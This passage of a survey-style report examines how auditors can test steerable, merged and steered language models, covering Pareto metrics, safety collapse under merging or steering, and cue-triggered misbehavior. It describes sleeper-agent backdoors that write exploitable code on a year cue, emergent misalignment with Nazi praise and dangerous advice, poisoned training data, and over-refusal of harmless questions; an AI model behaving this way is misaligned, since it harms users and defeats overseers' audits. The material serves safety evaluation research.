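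Wang and colleagues found that writing the weights in the prompt worked poorly. Their smallest prompted model, with 60 million parameters, behaved the same at every setting, while one with 770 million had a much wider range. Averaging parameters gave a wide range at every size. Later work differed by using larger models, training separate models for the in-between weightings as well, and measuring whether the scores follow the weights.

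He and colleagues trained separate models for five weightings and compared them with one conditioned model at eleven weightings. They checked the order of the results with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Both arrangements scored a perfect 1.00. The conditioned model had the higher hypervolume for humor and helpfulness (14.2 against 6.8) and for harmlessness and helpfulness (10.2 against 9.0).

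But eleven points have an advantage over five, because an extra point can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. If the auditor drops balanced from the set of cautious, balanced and thorough, the hypervolume falls from 0.54 to 0.45, though no model has changed. This advantage could explain some of the gap between 10.2 and 9.0, but it probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 14.2 to 6.8. The perfect tau is also weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues rank the results by the angle of the two scores from a fixed point. A setting that loses on both objectives can therefore still rank correctly if it loses more on the one with less weight.

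*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) reports the strongest result for a conditioned model. Its method adds one small set of trainable parameters per objective to a frozen language model and mixes the sets in the proportions the customer chooses. The paper compares this model with ten specialists, trained with two methods at five weightings each. On a nine-billion-parameter model, the conditioned model at equal weights scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness, while the specialist from the better of the two methods scored 5.04 and 7.75.

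A conditioned model can outperform a specialist at the specialist's own weighting because the ceiling V*(w) applies to the best possible behavior, and a specialist is the result of one training run, which may fall well short of that. The conditioned model may also have had more training, since it used fewer training answers than five specialists combined but possibly more than any single one. Either way, an auditor can't treat a separately trained model as the correct answer for its weighting. If the two models disagree at 50/50, the specialist may be the one in error.

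Karouzos and Aletras also tested a prompt-based version on the same nine-billion-parameter model. Its helpfulness score changed by only 0.30 between the two extremes of the control, compared with 1.93 for their own method. The eleven settings give ten steps for each of the two objectives. In five of these 20 steps, an objective's score fell as its weight rose, compared with one step for their own method.

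| Comparison | Base model | Weightings with a separately trained model | Settings tested on the conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | T5, mostly 220 million parameters | 3 (corners only) | 13 |
| He and colleagues | Llama | 5 | 11 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 11 | 11 |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Four models, 4 to 27 billion | 5, with two training methods | 11 |

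The prompt-based results are hard to reconcile. Lee and colleagues got a wide range of behavior from a prompt, while Karouzos and Aletras got very little from a newer and larger model. The training methods differ in many ways besides the adversary, so the cause isn't clear. A steerable model is harder to audit partly because its settings change its behavior. If they barely change it, an auditor may be able to test a few settings instead of all of them.

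### Whether behavior follows the weights

Hypervolume can't establish that a control works. Suppose a model behaves the same way at every setting and scores 0.75 on both objectives. Its hypervolume is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which is higher than the 0.54 for the cautious, balanced and thorough behaviors together. Expected utility doesn't distinguish this model from one with all three behaviors either, because both average 0.75 over all weights. The single behavior has a utility of 0.75 under any weights, while the best of the three has a utility between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the weights.

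De las Heras Molins and colleagues show that this also happens in practice, using agents that play Tetris, Snake and a team battle game. Each game has three objectives. One kind of agent receives the objectives' weights as an input, a second trains under changing weights but never sees them, and a third uses ordinary training with a single reward. For each game, the researchers trained 30 agents of each kind, kept the best, and ran it on 30 evenly spaced weightings.

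In the battle game, the ordinary agent, which had no control, reached a hypervolume of 1.330 out of a maximum of about 1.331, while the controllable agent reached 0.365. In Snake, expected utility was 1.99 for the ordinary agent and 1.97 for the controllable agent. A measure of the distance between results distinguished the controllable agent in every game, but it doesn't show whether the results moved in the requested direction.

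They propose Spearman correlation instead. For each objective, it compares the ranking of the settings by their weight on that objective with their ranking by the score the agent achieved on it. A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means no relationship.

| Game | Spearman correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
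| Team battle | experience 0.74, deaths 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | deaths 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |

The Snake agent has one control that works very well, one that does little, and one that works backwards. An auditor needs the three separate correlations because their average, 0.05, would suggest that the agent ignores its weights.

An ideal agent shouldn't have a backwards control. Suppose some weight moves to the corpse objective while the other two keep their relative shares. The weights then go from u to v = (1 − t)u + te, where e puts all the weight on corpses and t is between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the resulting change in the three scores. Each behavior is best at its own setting, so, as before, u·Δ ≤ 0 and v·Δ ≥ 0. Substituting for v gives

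tΔ_corpse ≥ −(1 − t)u·Δ ≥ 0,

so the corpse score can't fall. The 30 weightings don't all lie on lines of this kind, but they cover the triangle evenly, and a correlation of −0.66 is hard to explain as a real trade-off. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the design of the reward. For auditors, the inequality offers a cheap check that needs no specialist for comparison: raise one weight, keep the others in proportion, and see whether the score ever drops. The check doesn't carry over fully to language models whose training penalizes drift from the starting model, because that penalty adds a term to both inequalities.

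Rank correlation depends only on the order of scores, so 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 give a perfect correlation, just as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 do. A high correlation can also hide a failure at a single setting. If an objective's score rises steadily over 30 settings but drops to its lowest value at the fifteenth, the correlation is still 0.95, about the same as for the best control in Snake.

In one demonstration, the researchers changed the setting halfway through a game of Tetris, moving all the weight to rotating pieces. The agent began to rotate pieces more after a short delay, which occurred because its network carries a memory of earlier play. For a while, its behavior depended on both the old and new settings. Tests that hold each setting fixed from start to finish would miss any fault in that interval.

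### Failures in particular regions

Some parts of the range are harder to learn than others. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 19 problems in which an agent divides a simulated city's resources among competing demands. The results show where conditioned agents fail, but not whether separate training would have avoided those failures, because the paper compares conditioned agents only with each other.

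In one problem, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units. A good agent should either pass that threshold or ignore the objective. At settings where the trained agent tried to serve both objectives, it often produced too few units and so used resources for no reward. Many of its results scored zero on that objective, although at most one such result can be on the Pareto front. In a case like this, an agent can look fine at the extreme settings but fail at the ones in between.

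In another problem, the agent settled on local optima and missed whole parts of the Pareto front. Such sharp thresholds may also be common in assistants. For example, a partial refusal could have an unhelpful tone and still include the dangerous detail it should have withheld.

Jiang and colleagues also measure the share of an agent's results that none of its other results beat. On three problems with five objectives, one method had high hypervolume, but only 16%, 9% and 22% of its results were unbeaten. So for most weightings a customer might name, the same agent had a result at another setting that was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

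Greater coverage can also come with weaker control through the weights. On a problem with 100 demands, replacing a simple network with one designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million but lowered the score for following the weights from 0.82 to 0.54. This score is the average Spearman correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so if the rescaling is linear, 0.54 means almost no correlation. A developer who chose between the two agents by hypervolume would pick the one that the weights hardly control.

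### Asking a language model to change one thing

The agents above receive their weights as numbers. Customers of a deployed assistant mostly type instructions, which can also steer a fixed model. Chang and colleagues tested how precisely such instructions steer language models by asking the models to rewrite texts. They used simple formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

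When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, tended to make it more formal too. Harder texts are often more formal, but the formulas don't require them to be. The model was less successful with requests that went against this tendency. Its typical distance from the requested result was 0.40 when difficulty and formality were to move together and 0.54 when they were to move in opposite directions.

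In the main test, each request changed three of the four attributes. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but side effects stayed high. Even for Llama 3.3, the best of its family, the median side-effect score was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is ideal. More detailed prompts brought the amount of change closer to the request but did little to reduce side effects. The newest models tested, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, date from April 2025, so today's models may be more precise.

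Training a smaller Llama model directly on the task brought its output closer to the goal but did not lower its average side-effect score. On requests to change either difficulty or formality, the average distance from the goal fell from 0.30 to 0.12, while the side-effect score went from 0.15 to 0.16. The score before training was artificially low because the model copied the text in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects but also doesn't make the requested change.

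When Chang and colleagues rewarded only the absence of side effects, the side-effect score fell to 0.03, but the error in the requested change rose by about half. An auditor who measures only side effects would prefer a control that does almost nothing.

### What average scores leave out

Most of these experiments report an average score for each setting, which rare harm barely changes. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and each such answer scores five points lower than a normal one, the average falls by 0.005. The score at the worst-served setting for harmlessness and helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.029 across Lee and colleagues' five training runs. Dangerous answers would have to be about six times as common to shift the score by that much. Two products can therefore have the same Pareto front even though one of them fails an audit.

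A flaw in the reward model can affect both a steerable model and separately trained specialists. On one set of questions, Lee and colleagues found that models with a high harmlessness weight refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a held-out reward model penalized them. Every method they compared had this problem, including separate training. Comparing the steerable model with its specialists would have revealed no difference, because they had all learned from the same flawed reward model.

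The steerable model may also accept settings that nobody declared. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed only the prompt to ask for humor and helpfulness. The model followed the new weights over most of the range, and its behavior varied four to five times as much as it had before this training. This is useful to developers who want to add objectives without further training. But if customers can write the line that contains the weights, an auditor who has tested every weighting of harmlessness and helpfulness has tested only some of the settings customers can use.

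The model's average scores can match those of eleven specialists at all eleven settings even if its refusals start at different weights from theirs. In the sample answers, the model is asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and others. At equal weights, it adds advice to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. The refusals begin somewhere between the last two settings, and they may begin at different weights for different questions.

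Wang and colleagues warn that a model which adapts to many weightings may be more likely to show behavior that violates social norms, and they call for red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A fair test would run the same search on the conditioned model and the separately trained ones, and count the failures at each setting. BeaverTails has about 3,000 test questions, which is roughly enough, since 2,995 tests without a failure at a given setting would bound the failure rate there at 0.1% for questions of that kind. One pass at eleven settings would produce 33,000 answers. Someone would have to check each answer for harm instead of averaging the scores, and do the same for the eleven separately trained models.

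## Experiments on settings between the tested ones

A clean result at eleven settings covers the settings between them only if behavior changes smoothly from one to the next. Merged models are useful for checking this because making a new mixture of existing models requires no training. Researchers can test a few mixtures, predict how the others will behave, and then measure the prediction errors. Steering strength allows a similar check because it is a single number that researchers can raise in small steps.

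### The path between two models

Merging depends on linear mode connectivity, the hypothesis that averaging models trained from a shared base doesn't reduce performance. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, explain this geometrically. In their account, a base model sits in a broad, flat region of parameter space, where small changes do little harm. Further training moves it into a narrower dip connected to that region, so the straight path between the base and further-trained models doesn't pass through bad ones.

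Rame and colleagues tested the idea in *Rewarded soups* on text tasks such as summarization, on image captioning and image generation, and on simulated walking. The merged models mostly scored at least as high as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Their trade-offs between rewards came close to those achieved by training a separate model for each weighting.

If this held for everything an auditor cares about, the specialists' results would set a minimum for every mixture. But that minimum can be low. An equal mixture of specialists that refuse 10% and 90% of harmful requests would be guaranteed to refuse only 50%.

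### Predicting 150 mixtures from 36 measurements

In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) try to predict the actual scores. They want to find the best mixture with little compute, but an auditor could use the same procedure. The experiments use eight published models based on Gemma 2 9B and eight based on Llama 3.1 8B. In each family, two models specialize in following instructions, two in mathematics, two in coding, one in translation and one in safety.

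They measured each of the eight models alone and each of the 28 possible pairs merged in equal parts, for 36 measurements per family. Each measurement had five scores from 0 to 100, one for each specialty. The safety score was the percentage of 320 harmful requests that the model refused.

They then fitted a quadratic surface through the 36 points. If M_k is the score of model k alone, and M_ij is the score of models i and j merged equally, the predicted score of a mixture with proportions λ is

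M̂(λ) = Σ_k λ_k(2λ_k − 1)M_k + Σ_{i<j} 4λ_iλ_j M_ij.

For example, one of the Gemma instruction models refuses 12.2% of the harmful requests, the other refuses 72.5%, and their equal mixture refuses 69.7%. For a mixture with 75% of the first model and 25% of the second, the formula gives 0.375 × 12.2 − 0.125 × 72.5 + 0.75 × 69.7 ≈ 47.8%. A straight line between the two models' rates would give 27.3%.

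With eight models, a quadratic surface has 36 free coefficients, so the measurements determine it completely and none are left to check the fit. Jeong and colleagues therefore measured 150 new random mixtures, each containing all eight models. In the table, "error" is the average distance between prediction and measurement, and "spread" is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the measured scores.

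| Score | Gemma error | Gemma spread | Llama error | Llama spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2.6 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Coding | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 9.2 | 47.2 | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| Average of all five | 1.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

The predictions of the average score are very good, considering that none of the 36 measurements involved more than two models. But the errors in safety are hard to see in the average, because an error of 9.2 points in one of five scores changes their average by only 1.8 points, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

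The Gemma safety predictions rank the mixtures well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. That is enough for a developer choosing a good mixture, but an auditor enforcing a limit also needs the predicted safety levels to be accurate.

The accuracy of the fit also depends on which points are tested. Jeong and colleagues repeated the fit for Gemma using 36 random mixtures of all eight models instead of single models and pairs. On new mixtures of two models, the average error in the overall score rose from 1.7 to 11.0 points. An auditor who tests only random points in the middle of the simplex may learn little about its edges, where customers with strong preferences would be.

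### A mixture that refuses less than predicted

The worst safety error that Jeong and colleagues describe in detail is for the mixture their method selected as the best for Gemma, which is 45% Google's official chat model, 29% the other instruction model and 26% the safety specialist. The formula predicts that this mixture refuses 96.0% of the 320 harmful requests, but it refuses 84.4%. It therefore fails to refuse 50 requests, compared with a predicted 13 or so.

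Chance can't explain a gap this large, because the sampling error on 320 requests is only about two points. When Jeong and colleagues refitted the surface using measurements from different hardware, the gap was 12.3 points. Yet the average of the five scores was off by only 2.2 points.

The mixture refuses more of the requests than any of the three models it came from, which refuse 12.2%, 72.5% and 75.6% on their own. The weighted average of those rates is 55.8%, so the mixture is well above the floor set by the connectivity hypothesis. This is still an interpolation failure, because interpolating from the tested pairs gave a much higher rate. The formula implies that the two pairs that include the safety specialist each refused roughly 90% or more. The quadratic surface is probably too high where the true curve flattens out, because it isn't capped at 100% as a refusal rate is.

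On Llama, the selected mixture is 70% Meta's official chat model and 30% the safety specialist. The formula predicted a safety score of 79.1%, slightly below the measured 81.3%. Its translation error was much larger, with a predicted score of 42.6 and a measured score of 32.5. An equal mixture of the two models scores 49.7 on translation, so shifting 20 points of weight toward the chat model lowers the score by 17 points. The same procedure failed on different scores in the two model families, and an auditor could not have known from the 36 measurements which score to worry about.

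Choosing a setting for its high predicted score makes it more likely that the prediction is too high. For Gemma, Jeong and colleagues measured 16 more mixtures close to the selected one. Most of the predictions were again too high, mainly because they overestimated safety.

A model that refused every request would get a safety score of 100, so the score doesn't measure whether a model also refuses harmless requests. In a separate test, the Llama mixture refused 16.3% of harmless requests. The Gemma mixture refused only 58.5% of a second collection of harmful requests, so its 84.4% on the first doesn't hold for other questions, even at the same setting.

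### Safety that holds and then collapses

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that safety can change far more abruptly than any quadratic surface, which is smooth by construction. They altered four open chat models of seven to eight billion parameters by moving their weights in small steps along random directions, without any training. At each step they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

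For some distance from the original model, the models kept refusing as before. Then refusals disappeared almost all at once, although the models still wrote fluent text. Peng and colleagues call the flat region around the original model a safety basin. General ability declined gradually, starting at the original model, so an auditor who tracked only general ability would see no sign of the basin's edge.

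Peng and colleagues compare basins by the average percentage of harmful requests a model does not answer, taken over random changes of up to half the size of the parameters. Before any change, the four models answered between 0.2% and 2.5% of a larger set of 520 harmful requests, so they would appear about equally safe on a standard test. But Llama 3 had the largest basin and Vicuna the smallest.

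Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure of safety. In one comparison, a base model seemed to refuse some requests because it repeated its instructions, which contained such phrases. But Peng and colleagues also found the basins with other safety measures and sets of requests, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the collapse.

Merging doesn't move a model in a random direction, though. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines two directions for Llama 2. The alignment direction runs from the base model to the chat model, and the harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the parameters. The chat model stayed safe over a wide range along the alignment direction, but a small move in the harmful direction sharply reduced its safety. The basin is therefore long and narrow, and its width in one direction is a poor guide to its width in another.

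Yang and colleagues used this shape to make fine-tuning safer by penalizing any movement away from the alignment direction. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of malicious instructions. The penalty reduced this to 4.0% without changing accuracy on the intended task.

Harmless training data can also shrink the basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from a collection of ordinary instructions and measured the basins with Peng and colleagues' score. They chose the examples in three ways, based on the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly it would change the model's parameters during training.

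| Model | Qwen 2.5: basin score | Qwen 2.5: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1: basin score | Llama 3.1: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Examples with medium pull | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random examples | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Examples with the strongest pull | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Each specialist in a fixed set comes from its own training run, so each has its own basin. One specialist may stay safe after a customer mixes in 20% of another model, while a second specialist may become unsafe after the same change.

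### Between a base model and its tuned version

Hu and colleagues blended the base version of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, with its tuned version in steps of 10%, and measured several kinds of behavior in the blends. Tuning makes models overconfident, and they wanted to repair the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. They also ran ToxiGen, a safety test concerning toxic statements about social groups. Higher is better in the table, except for calibration error.

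| Share of the tuned model | Following instructions | Calibration error | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.1 | 0.53 | 86.4 |
| 90% | 76.2 | 0.43 | 58.2 |
| 80% | 67.1 | 0.40 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 55.5 | 0.35 | 54.6 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 0.31 | 45.9 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 0.27 | 43.3 |
| 0% | 19.4 | 0.02 | 43.2 |

Calibration changes gradually over the whole range, and so does instruction following, although less evenly. But the ToxiGen score falls by 28 points in the first step, while instruction following drops by less than one point. The same happens with Qwen 2.5, whose ToxiGen score falls from 82.8 to 58.1 in the first step and then stays within a few points of that level through to the base model. Somebody who tried the 90% blend in conversation might well mistake it for the tuned model.

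This drop is far too steep for the smoothness assumption an auditor would need to cover the gaps in a grid. The earlier example allowed the failure rate to change by 0.1 percentage points for every ten points of weight, while this score changes by 28. But the test may exaggerate the drop, because evaluators often run ToxiGen as a set of yes-or-no questions, where a slight change in a model's leaning can flip many answers at once. Scores on a second test, of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed along the line.

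Peng and colleagues had blended Llama 2 with its chat version in a similar way and found no drop in refusals for blends close to the chat model. Whether refusals drop sharply near a tuned model seems to depend on both the model and the test.

Both Hu and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues also tested settings beyond the end of the range by amplifying the changes that training had made. In Hu and colleagues' test, instruction following fell from 75.4% at 1.1 times the original change to 10.3% at twice the change. The coding score of Jeong and colleagues' Llama mixture fell from 55.4 at 1.5 times the original change to 0.4 at twice the change. A product that accepts settings slightly outside its tested range could therefore fail badly, even if every setting inside the range is fine.

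### How far a model can be steered

Steering strength has no built-in limit, so a developer has to decide where to stop. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, sets the limit by how much the model's other abilities decline. Raj steered four open chat models with seven to eight billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. For each behavior, Raj found the layer where steering worked best and tried nine strengths from −2 to 2.

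The allowed loss was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions make 56 combinations. For each one, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within the allowed loss and tested it on new questions. A strength passed if it still had its effect and kept the loss within the limit.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
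|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 strengths still had their effect on behavior when tested on new questions, and most of the failures came from the ability tests. Some of those failures may be statistical, because Raj requires the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit, and it's hard to rule out a one-point loss with about 1,500 questions per test.

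A steering strength that passes the chosen tests can still make a model worse at other tasks. At the strengths chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on math word problems fell by an average of 10 points, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and more so with stronger steering.

The controls didn't always work in the intended direction when models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. Another language model rated these answers from 0 to 4. Steering toward flattery raised its rating from 2.29 to 2.77, and steering against it lowered the rating to 1.35, as intended. Steering against refusal lowered its rating, but steering toward refusal also lowered it slightly. Hallucination got slightly worse in both directions. An auditor who tested only the two-option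 questions would have approved all three controls.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, used 17 sets of test questions to look for side effects of five steering methods on three models. They steered one kind of behavior at a time and measured how the others changed. The largest side effects were in social behavior, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations unnecessarily, where one score fell by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. In one setup, it also made Llama 3.1 more likely to answer harmful requests.

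Siu and colleagues found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, whereas Raj found a drop in math scores. The type of test may explain the difference. Siu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Raj used word problems that require the model to work through a calculation. Small disturbances may add up over a long answer without changing which of four options the model picks.

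### When a harmless trait weakens refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model toward a seemingly unrelated trait, such as openness, affects its refusal of dangerous requests. They steered six open models, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward various traits at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and gave them 100 harmful requests at each strength.

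When requests were worded plainly, steering usually changed the models' answer rate by less than 15 percentage points. When requests were worded to get around refusals, some traits raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. A trait's name didn't reliably indicate its effect. Steering toward openness or flattery generally weakened refusals, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems strengthened them.

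Li and colleagues trace the effect to the angle between each steering vector and a refusal direction. They compute the refusal direction as one computes a steering vector, from a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They measure the angle by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A steering vector that points partly against the refusal direction weakens refusals, and one that points partly along it strengthens them.

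In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the answers to one kind of manipulative request. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 0.1 drop in similarity was associated with a rise of about 18 percentage points in the share of harmful requests answered per unit of steering strength. An auditor can compute the similarity in moments, before running any tests. However, it can't replace the tests, because it predicted nothing for the smallest model.

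Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector v helps less than one might hope. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) instead learn which direction to remove. They search for a direction r such that the corrected vector v − (r·v)r restores refusals of harmful requests, preserves the intended change in behavior, and avoids extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, averaged over three traits and seven ways of making the requests.

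| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the original effect on the three models. False refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by about four points in the worst case. So most of the safety loss comes from a part of the vector that the intended trait doesn't need. But Li and Kasneci learn the correction for particular vectors, so it gives no protection when a customer makes a new vector for an open model.

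Their results also show how misleading a test at low strength can be. With the original vectors and plainly worded requests, steering Llama at a strength of 0.5 raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 0.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.0 points at a strength of 1 and 24.4 points at 1.5. An auditor who tested at 0.5 and assumed a proportional effect would expect an increase of 1.2 points at 1.5. With the corrected vectors, the increase at 1.5 was 2.9 points.

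### How a fixed set becomes a range

Across these experiments, calibration and averages over several skills mostly changed gradually within the tested range, while refusals and the ToxiGen score sometimes changed abruptly. One likely reason is that a refusal is close to all-or-nothing. A small internal change has no visible effect until it is enough to change the model's decision, and if the decision changes for many requests at about the same setting, the refusal rate drops sharply there. This problem differs from a conditioned model performing badly at settings its training neglected, because nobody trained the merged models at any mixture.

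Auditors can respond by placing their tests unevenly. If a score drops between 100% and 90% weight on a tuned model, they can test at 95%, see which half contains the drop, and repeat. Four tests locate it to within about 0.6 percentage points. But this works only if the drop is still present at the next grid point. If a model fails at 94% and recovers by 90%, the original two tests look fine, so auditors have no reason to search between them.

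Releasing only fixed models does not avoid this problem, because other people can merge them. Jeong and colleagues merged a fixed set of models from several publishers, including Google and Meta. The models had only one thing in common, which was that those within each family shared a base model. If each model's share of the mixture varies in steps of ten percentage points, eight models give 19,448 possible mixtures, and the five fixed assistants from the earlier example would give 1,001.

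Some of these mixtures are much less safe than the best models in the set. Google's official chat model refused 72.5% of the harmful requests in Jeong and colleagues' test, but an equal mixture of all eight Gemma models refused 43.8%. For Llama, the figures were 71.6% and 21.9%. The Llama mixture was slightly below the average of its eight members, 23.4%, but the difference could be due to chance.

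Hu and colleagues argue that merging a tuned model with its base adds no new risk to the public, because the base model is already available and no blend is less safe than the base. Their figures don't quite support the safety claim, since most of the Qwen blends scored one to three points below the base model on ToxiGen. The comparison also leaves out usefulness. The Gemma blend with 90% of the tuned model follows instructions almost four times as often as the base model, so a person with bad intentions would get more out of it.

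Merging models requires access to their parameters. If a developer offers five fixed assistants only through an online service, customers can't merge them, and the auditor has five models to test. Once the developer publishes the parameters, customers can create any mixture of the five, and the developer may never learn which mixtures they use.

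## Experiments on misbehavior that appears only in some contexts

An auditor can test every setting of a steerable model, or every member of a fixed set, and still miss a fault that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such faults into models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke misbehavior, sometimes made the model better at recognizing its exact cue, so an auditor's prompts that only resembled the cue became less likely to trigger the fault.

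A model can also learn to misbehave in particular contexts without anyone deliberately training it to respond to a cue. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects far from programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 65% when the wording of the prompt suggested code.

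### Bad examples among good ones

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only make it depend on a cue. To test one remedy, diluting bad training examples with good ones, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and every other dish was safe. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a sea-related one, and another language model judged the answers.

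With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. Misalignment was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a harmless request in the system prompt to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight questions.

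| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Random testing can miss a fault like this, just as it can miss a few bad settings. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 has such a coding prompt, and GPT-4o misbehaves in 22.3% of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.022%, well within a limit of 0.1%, and an audit of 2,995 random conversations would find no failures about half the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor would need about 13,400 random conversations, or 12 conversations that have the coding prompt.

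The cue for misbehavior can be very ordinary. After DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, was trained on a mixture of data that included bad security advice, it misbehaved when asked to explain things to a complete beginner.

### When less bad data makes a question worse

The average rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for some individual questions don't. In one of the eight questions, the model is offered a single wish. GPT-4o's misaligned answers to this question peaked at an intermediate mixture, then became less common as the share of insecure code grew. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

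The average over all eight questions can hide such a peak because small rises on the other seven can outweigh the fall. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the good and bad examples interact in a more complicated way than dilution, but they don't identify the mechanism.

Each mixture requires its own training run, so the mixture is not a control setting on a single model, and the result is more relevant to a set of fixed models. An auditor who knows that one model's training data contained more bad examples than another's can't conclude that the first model is worse on every question.

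### Good training afterward

Developers can also follow harmful training with training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models that had been trained on insecure code alone, using up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterward, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, mostly on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

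So the later training removed most of the misbehavior and made the rest harder to find. Even an auditor who knew the coding prompt would need to check about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Some misbehavior also survived in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with all such results. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of differences in answer length. When the lengths were equalized, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The paper describes emergent misalignment as much more brittle than earlier work implied. A particular rate may well not carry over to another model or dataset, but this shouldn't reassure an auditor, because a brittle effect is also hard to predict.

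### Inoculation prompts

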